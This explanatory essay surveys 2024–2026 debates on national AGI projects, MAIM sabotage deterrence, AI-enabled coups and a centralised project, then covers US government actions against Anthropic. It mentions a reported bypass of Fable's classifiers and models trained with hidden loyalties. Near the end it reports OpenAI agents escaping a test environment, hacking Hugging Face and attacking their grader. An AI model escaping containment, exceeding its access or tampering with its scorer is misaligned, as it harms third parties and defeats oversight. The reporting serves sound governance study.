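Aschenbrenner wrote that he would almost never favour heavy state involvement in technology, and had thought the same about AGI "until I joined an AI lab". His reason was that the laboratories were not equipped for the task, which he could at least observe from inside. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his claims, still finds the combination of libertarian and nationaliser odd. He also launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he stood to gain financially if investors believed his forecast.

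Critics doubted the forecast. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that its dates relied on assumptions needing more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that every army depends on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private firms. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence is more like a nuclear weapon than steel, and governments do not let companies own finished nuclear weapons.

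In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supported greater government involvement on the grounds that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory, but warned that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. By December 2026, with Aschenbrenner's deadline still ahead, the government had used its power over one company's models, but the leading laboratories were still separate businesses.

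### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that a national project would provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. Dan Hendrycks had co-founded the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They described the project as a compound in the American desert that satellites could see and missiles could hit, and said many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They did not think China would wait for the United States to finish.

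They proposed relying on deterrence instead, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the cold-war stalemate in which neither side could launch its nuclear weapons and survive. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. One country begins a project to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rival considers how this might end. If the country loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate the rival.
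3. Both outcomes threaten the rival's survival, so it has reason to disable the project without knowing which is more likely.
4. The country cannot reliably protect its project. Moving data centres underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in.
5. Expecting sabotage, the country does not make the attempt, and its rival holds back for the same reason.

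The sabotage could start covertly, with spies finding out what a project was doing. Insiders might then tamper with its training data, or hackers might make its chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed poorly and nobody knew why. If that didn't work, a government could openly attack the cooling or power systems, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

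Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to agree in advance on what each step meant, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also wanted large data centres built far from cities, and inspections to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a chatbot service. An AI might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. They hoped the stalemate would give countries time to negotiate a better arrangement.

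*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that the scheme would be stable only if each country could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits deterrence with slowing both sides, but says that AI-driven monitoring may make covert sabotage infeasible. Countries could then deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

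Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A rival therefore has to guess when a project has become intolerable. If it waits too long, it may lose the chance to stop the project, and if it strikes too early, it may start a war over a minor advance.

The argument also applies to private projects, since China would have as much to fear from a superintelligence built by an American company, although a declared national project makes the intention clearer and puts more of the targets in one place. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". Three months later, Wang joined one of them, Meta, to lead its superintelligence work. The paper describes MAIM as the situation AI superpowers were already in, but American and Chinese developers kept racing through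 2026, so the threat of sabotage had evidently not deterred them yet.

### AI-enabled coups

Other critics worried about what would happen if the project succeeded. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published *AI-enabled coups*. The paper argues that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse, but that their consent will no longer be needed once AI can do their jobs.

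They described three ways this might happen. A head of government could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside an AI project could secretly train a model to serve one person, and if that model helped build its successors, the hidden loyalty might spread to systems the army later bought. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use thousands of copies to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had much weaker models. Their proposed remedies included rules against AI systems helping with coups, independent audits to look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities.

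This undermines Aschenbrenner's main reassurance, which was that generals would refuse illegal orders. An army of obedient AI systems might not contain any generals who would refuse. Aschenbrenner himself observed that chief executives would not need their employees, and this applies equally to presidents.

A coup could also increase the risk of losing control of AI. One participant in the online discussion of the report argued that a plotter would have to trust AI systems to take power and could not easily have people supervise them, so a misaligned system might take power for itself.

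### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compared having one project with having several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found that the advantages usually claimed for centralisation were less certain than they looked.

| | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | No Western competitors | Regulation can slow the race, and rivals have reason to expose each other's faults |
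| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause | China might centralise too, and bureaucracy might slow the American project |
| Security | Fewer systems to protect, with government help | A single project attracts earlier and more serious attacks, and government can help several companies |
| Power | Congress could impose checks and require the project to sell access | Competitors check each other and have to sell their best models to keep up |

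Their conclusion rested on the last row. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly has no rivals to lose them to. Congress could order a monopoly to share, but they asked what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power. They concluded that it was very unclear whether centralising would be good, and guessed that it would probably be bad.

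They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many advocates do. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for a long pause at the critical moment. They also thought that a well-designed single project could be better than badly regulated competition. For example, the project might only train and test the basic models, and be required to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, likewise proposed seven features to make centralisation safer if the US government chose it.

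Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a later note by one of their colleagues, tentatively favours a monopoly shared by several democracies. It would be based on Intelsat, the consortium that governments formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Members would ban all other frontier training, and countries that broke the rules would lose their AI-related trade.

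The United States might join to share costs and secure its chip supply, since the founders would include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making chips. But the plan relies on these legal limits surviving after the AI exists, and Hadshar and Davidson doubted that they would. The note's author has also grown more hesitant, because AI may improve less explosively than the author once expected and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Both would make a monopoly less necessary.

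### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusted every kind of monopoly. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without handing more power to a central authority, an approach he called "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He had also run nine polls on Twitter, and Import AI (2023) reported that in all of them most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let one group monopolise it, whether a company, a government or an international body. The polls were unscientific, but they suggest that being international would not be enough to earn a laboratory the public's trust.

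Buterin illustrated the idea in *d/acc* (2025) with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring gives early warning, buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that can detect the virus in a breath. About 60% of people follow their testers' instructions to wear masks or stay at home, which is enough to end the outbreak without any authority forcing people to comply.

One objection is that attack may be easier than defence, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it often is. They share Amodei's worry that a cure would come long after an engineered virus, and add that power and water systems often run software that nobody has updated for years. Air filters would partly address the delay in finding a cure, because they work before anyone has identified the virus, but someone has to install them in time. Buterin accepts that decentralisation depends on defence. Where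 defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually "rule by the strongest". His plan therefore relies on people making defence easier before AI makes attack much easier.

AI safety researchers told Buterin that there might not be time, since AGI could be three years away and superintelligence six. He found this the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay, which had not proposed any specific way to slow down dangerous AI. In 2025 he proposed two. The first was legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, giving them a reason to secure it. The second, in case liability was not enough, was the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover every chip or none,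 so governments could not quietly exempt their own armies, which Buterin considered the most likely source of a disaster.

He criticised Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the race and then force limits on China. He thought that if the world had to restrict computing power, it should restrict everyone equally.

Buterin held to this position in 2026. Coinspeaker (2026) reported that in February he warned against the "unchecked speed" of AGI development. Energys' *Vitalik* (2026) reported that in March he responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres by saying he would rather have a global pause button. In April, on a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress.

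### Fewer developers or less power

Measures that reduce the number of dangerous actors increase the power of those that remain. This applies to a national project, to an international monopoly and, to a lesser extent, to keeping model weights secret. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning against a single project, concedes that having more developers may make it harder to keep safety standards high.

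The choice between one AI project and several can be finely balanced. In an invented example, five projects each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵). A single project has only a 3% chance of causing one by accident or theft, but its leaders might also use it to seize power. If competition between five projects would rule out a seizure, centralising reduces the total risk only when the chance of a seizure is below about 11%. Nobody knows the real figures, so advocates who agree about the trade-off can still reach opposite conclusions.

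Some proposals avoid the worst problems of a single project by separating the power to stop AI from the power to use it. The lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety signed the September 2026 letter asking Congress for binding standards, which would give government more authority over several private developers without making it a developer itself. Buterin's proposal to require weekly signatures for chips to keep running goes further, because the signing bodies could halt the chips but would gain no AI of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, and the Intelsat plan includes its own version of them.

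An off-switch can still be abused, since any of the three bodies in Buterin's proposal could threaten to withhold its signature. It also works only while dangerous AI needs industrial hardware. Buterin expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do about five years later.

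## US government power over Anthropic's models in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice used existing laws against Anthropic, though it did not set up a national AI project. Anthropic was asking for stricter regulation at the time. In March the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company withdrew them from its customers.

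### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic had worked closely with the armed forces and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. National security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. But Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

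Dario Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave different reasons for the exceptions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them. As models improve, the objection to weapons could therefore lapse, but the one to surveillance would become stronger.

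Amodei said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Negotiations continued, but Anthropic said the department's new contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either use, as Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported.

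On 27 February President Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be labelled a supply chain risk. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI the same day. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the label barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not in their other work. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March. Leaders in national security, business and technology had already expressed "serious concern" in a letter to Congress, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI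 Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026).

Two federal courts reached different conclusions about the supply chain risk label. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one version of it was "unlawful retaliation" and wrote that the government had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel version, which relied on a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing necessary national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law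 treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In November, Morse (2026) expected the full appeals court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Amodei had conceded that the department could choose another supplier. The label went further by stopping other companies from using Claude in their work for the department. The dispute is also relevant to fears of AI-enabled coups, because the government punished a developer for refusing, and a developer's refusal might be one of the few checks left on an army of obedient AI systems.

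### A voluntary system and its first test

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company thought a general release unsafe. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. This was a staged release, like that of GPT-2 in 2019, but the danger was now much easier to demonstrate. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a risk, but one of its agencies, the National Security Agency, was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

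On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers for early access to new frontier models. Under its voluntary framework, a company could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" to use it first, but did not have to wait for approval. The order divided the testing among several national security organisations instead of giving CAISI, the government's AI testing body, the main role. Days later, according to the newsletter, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

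Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later, on 9 June. A small number of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable's most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and block the model from answering them. Anthropic made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests too. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic warned at the launch that people would probably find ways around some of the safeguards.

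Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon reported a way past Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

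Officials and people close to Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of that Friday. Most of the details come from unnamed sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

| | Administration's account | Account from Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Fix the problem or withdraw the model | Withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, with no details given |
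| Anthropic's response | It brushed off the concerns | It never refused to fix a problem |
| Amodei | At a wellness retreat and out of reach | No retreat, and executives in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| What the bypass exposed | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | Minor findings that other public models could also produce |

### Is answering a prompt an export?

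US export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

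Commerce had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that the letters usually concern particular customers, and that nobody had used one so broadly before. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation meant to keep sensitive items from the military intelligence services of certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that he feared such services in China or Russia might use the models. But the order also covered Canadians and Germans. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

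The main legal doubt is whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything. The model's weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but someone who uses Fable over the internet never receives them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not already cover it.

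Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, which Anthropic has complained about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. If the chance of such laborious reconstruction does not make sharing software a controlled release, the chance of distillation probably should not make access to a model one.

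Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested another possible justification, that an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained, for example, information necessary for a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Rozenshtein still thought the order had a more plausible legal basis than the supply chain label. The government dropped the order without settling the question.

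### How serious was the danger?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could give someone a working cyberweapon and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. One official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

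The Center for AI Safety took the government's concern seriously. Its newsletter noted that Anthropic had judged the version without strict safeguards too dangerous for the public. It argued that Fable might be about as dangerous if people could easily bypass its safeguards, and that governments intervene when other technologies create foreseeable risks of that size.

This argument is sound, but it depends on the safeguards being easy to bypass, and most of the evidence suggests they were not. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had yet found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. After two more weeks of testing, it made a marginal-risk argument, reporting that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and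 agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government published no evidence for its more alarming account. Officials could not have known on 12 June what the later testing would show, but a short suspension for testing would have been easier to defend than an order that lasted "until further notice".

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and gave access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions if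 the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which in its tests blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch people who keep trying, and wrote that the rare responses that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

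### Who objected

Anthropic objected to the decision and to how the government had made it. It thought that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. It repeated its view that government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

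More than 50 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that the controls would take useful tools from defenders while attackers kept improving theirs, Turner reports in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*. This is a strong objection if the bypass was minor, since the order also shut out the trusted organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence. In AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a group of security researchers accepted that governments may regulate AI companies but asked for a more transparent process.

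*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the government had singled out Anthropic for a weakness that other leading models shared. It also noted that Mythos had sped up Anthropic's own research, which the order disrupted by cutting off its foreign employees. People who want AI to slow down might welcome the disruption, though it raises the old worry about handing the lead to less careful rivals.

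The suspicion of unfair treatment was reasonable. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Neither fact proves that Commerce acted out of spite. Later that month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which suggests a wider concern about hacking, although this was a request rather than a licence requirement.

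### Had advocates prepared usable standards?

The people involved in the June dispute had no agreed way to judge how bad a bypass was. That month Adrien Ecoffet and Joshua Achiam, who have both worked at OpenAI, argued about whether this was because the safety community had failed to prepare standards that officials could use or because others had blocked it.

There is evidence of failure. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company admitted that developers had no common standard for deciding which bypasses were most urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. No law prevented anyone from writing such a standard. By the end of June Anthropic had a draft, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on four criteria:

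- How much more can someone do with it than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the bypass into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The first criterion is close to the test of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024, but researchers had not turned that test into a rule an official could use to decide quickly whether to recall a model. Compute thresholds would not have helped either, because they cannot determine which test results justify a recall. Even the new draft does not specify a score at which a model must come off the market.

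There is also evidence that others hindered regulation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislators had to weaken a similar bill, and Congress passed no frontier AI law. The Trump administration gave the main testing role to security agencies instead of CAISI, the body best placed to develop public standards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

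The technical standard was missing mainly because nobody had finished the work, and the legal process was missing because politicians had refused to create it. A finished standard would have made Lutnick's decision easier to challenge, but without a law he could still have ignored the standard.

### Asking for the power and opposing its use

Amodei had called for government power to block dangerous models only days before the government blocked Anthropic's. His essay said that an independent assessment should come first and asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Lutnick's letter cited no independent assessment, applied to one company and gave no details of the danger, so Anthropic was consistent in applying the conditions it had stated in advance.

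The episode does not show that Anthropic would accept a fair decision against it. The company also disputed the facts and had a great deal of money at stake. A careful regulator could have examined the same report and suspended Fable for two weeks, and Anthropic would then have had to choose between upholding its principle and keeping Fable available.

Officials also say they asked the company to hold the models back before issuing an order. A developer that believes governments should be able to stop a release could have agreed to a brief voluntary suspension while experts checked the report. If Anthropic received only a demand to withdraw the model within 90 minutes, with no details, its reluctance is easier to understand.

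Resisting the Pentagon is consistent with wanting a regulator. In February the government wanted to use Claude with fewer restrictions than Anthropic would accept. A power to block dangerous releases limits developers without giving officials a more capable tool. But if the same administration holds that power and negotiates military contracts, being able to shut down a company's main product by private letter gives it leverage in those negotiations. Nobody has shown that officials used the power this way, but the possibility gives advocates who fear concentrated power a reason to insist on published criteria and court review.

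An advocate who thinks the next model might escape human control could reasonably care less about procedure, since an unfair order can still prevent a disaster. The June order fits this argument poorly, because officials were worried about hacking and foreign spies, and the order left Anthropic free to train its next model.

### The government's role after June

The June framework remained voluntary, but companies now had reason to treat it as compulsory. Kessler told the House committee that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they did not follow the framework (S&P Global, 2026). He said the June letter had needed no review by other departments, and denied that a phone call had prompted it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self,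 a Republican member, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

OpenAI was also unhappy with the arrangement. Sam Altman wrote that the limited release of GPT-5.6 "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", and the company called the government's reviews unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Some lawmakers in Europe took the order as a reason to build AI that the US government could not switch off.

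In July an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked a technology start-up. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) described the bill as an attempt to give the government a way to shut down rogue AI. A statute would at least replace the improvised use of export law. Whether it met Anthropic's conditions would depend on who could order a shutdown and what evidence they would need.

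Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The June executive order had begun to move AI policy towards the intelligence and security agencies, and Clayton's appointment continued that shift. The task force can coordinate those agencies, but the statutory process that Anthropic had asked for would require an act of Congress.

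## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its later call to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training dangerous models. Four months later, it asked Congress to let the government block such models. By the end of November, though no longer bound by its promise, the company had delayed its next model and was asking Congress to slow the whole industry.

### The 2023 promise

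Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, six months after the open letter calling for a pause. The policy ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The chatbots of the time were at ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe would reach ASL-3, and Anthropic would then need stronger protection against theft and misuse.

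According to the original text, which PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Unlike the pause in the open letter, this one had no date, bound only Anthropic, and had the definite purpose of finishing the safeguards.

Anthropic loosened some details of its pledge in October 2024. It had originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, but now required only more tests. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. But it added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research, because progress might then outpace the company's ability to evaluate the risks. It kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate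 safeguards".

Anthropic never had to pause to keep its promise. When Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the company had them ready.

### What changed in February 2026

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It divides the old requirements into plans the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

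For AI that can automate AI research, the policy's recommendation for all developers differs greatly from Anthropic's own plan. The policy recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful government, could use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to attempt ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and publish reports on the risks. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

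Anthropic explained the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused development to work on safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
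|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

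A model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. The policy contains no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, the most likely situation in a race. Anthropic had in effect adopted the best strategy in Katja Grace's simple 2022 game, which was to do whatever the rival does.

Anthropic's reasoning is respectable, but nothing in it was new. Advocates had worried about handing the lead to less careful rivals before Anthropic made its promise, and OpenAI and Google were already competing with it in 2023. Anthropic had not said then that the promise depended on what its rivals did. It withdrew the promise because of a forecast that keeping it would become too damaging, though it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The withdrawal looks more like a change of principle than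 a response to events.

The new policy did make Anthropic more open about the risks it takes. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when its models pose a significant danger, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve. An outside expert must review the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

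In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the revision the policy's most significant yet. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited the old policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write similar ones, which lawmakers in California and New York then drew on. But he complained that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

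Another critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. People who joined or defended Anthropic because they believed this had relied on a promise that the company could rewrite. Anthropic could reply that it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it in an emergency. But rivals and governments now have less reason to believe its next promise, which matters if it wants them to slow down together.

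### An option to pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their more capable successors. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's production systems. It argued that AI might soon be able to design its successors with little human help, which would increase the risk of losing control of them. It concluded that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

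The headline on Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) went further and described the company as urging a global pause. Anthropic had asked for the ability to pause but had not proposed using it yet, and it was not offering to stop alone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* includes that condition in its title. The position follows from the February policy, because if a pause by one company is useless or harmful, a company that still takes the danger seriously should want a way for everyone to pause together.

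The Council on Foreign Relations judged the report arguably more important than the government's order against Anthropic's models, which came eight days later. Some critics doubted that AI was so close to improving itself. The figure for code is weak evidence on this point, because a model can write most of the code while people still choose every experiment, but better evidence came in November.

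### The Hugging Face incident

In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing site. Dario Amodei later summarized the incident, drawing on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Without being asked to, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. They also tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored their performance.

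Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But nearly all the elements of the usual argument about loss of control were present: a goal the designers did not intend, attempts to gain unauthorized access, and an attack on the system that was judging the agents. Earlier debates had relied on thought experiments to illustrate these elements. The agents were apparently pursuing a good score, a much less ambitious goal than taking over the world, but according to the instrumental convergence argument, even modest goals can lead to harmful steps.

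### The employees' statement

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They also said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no means of slowing everyone at once.

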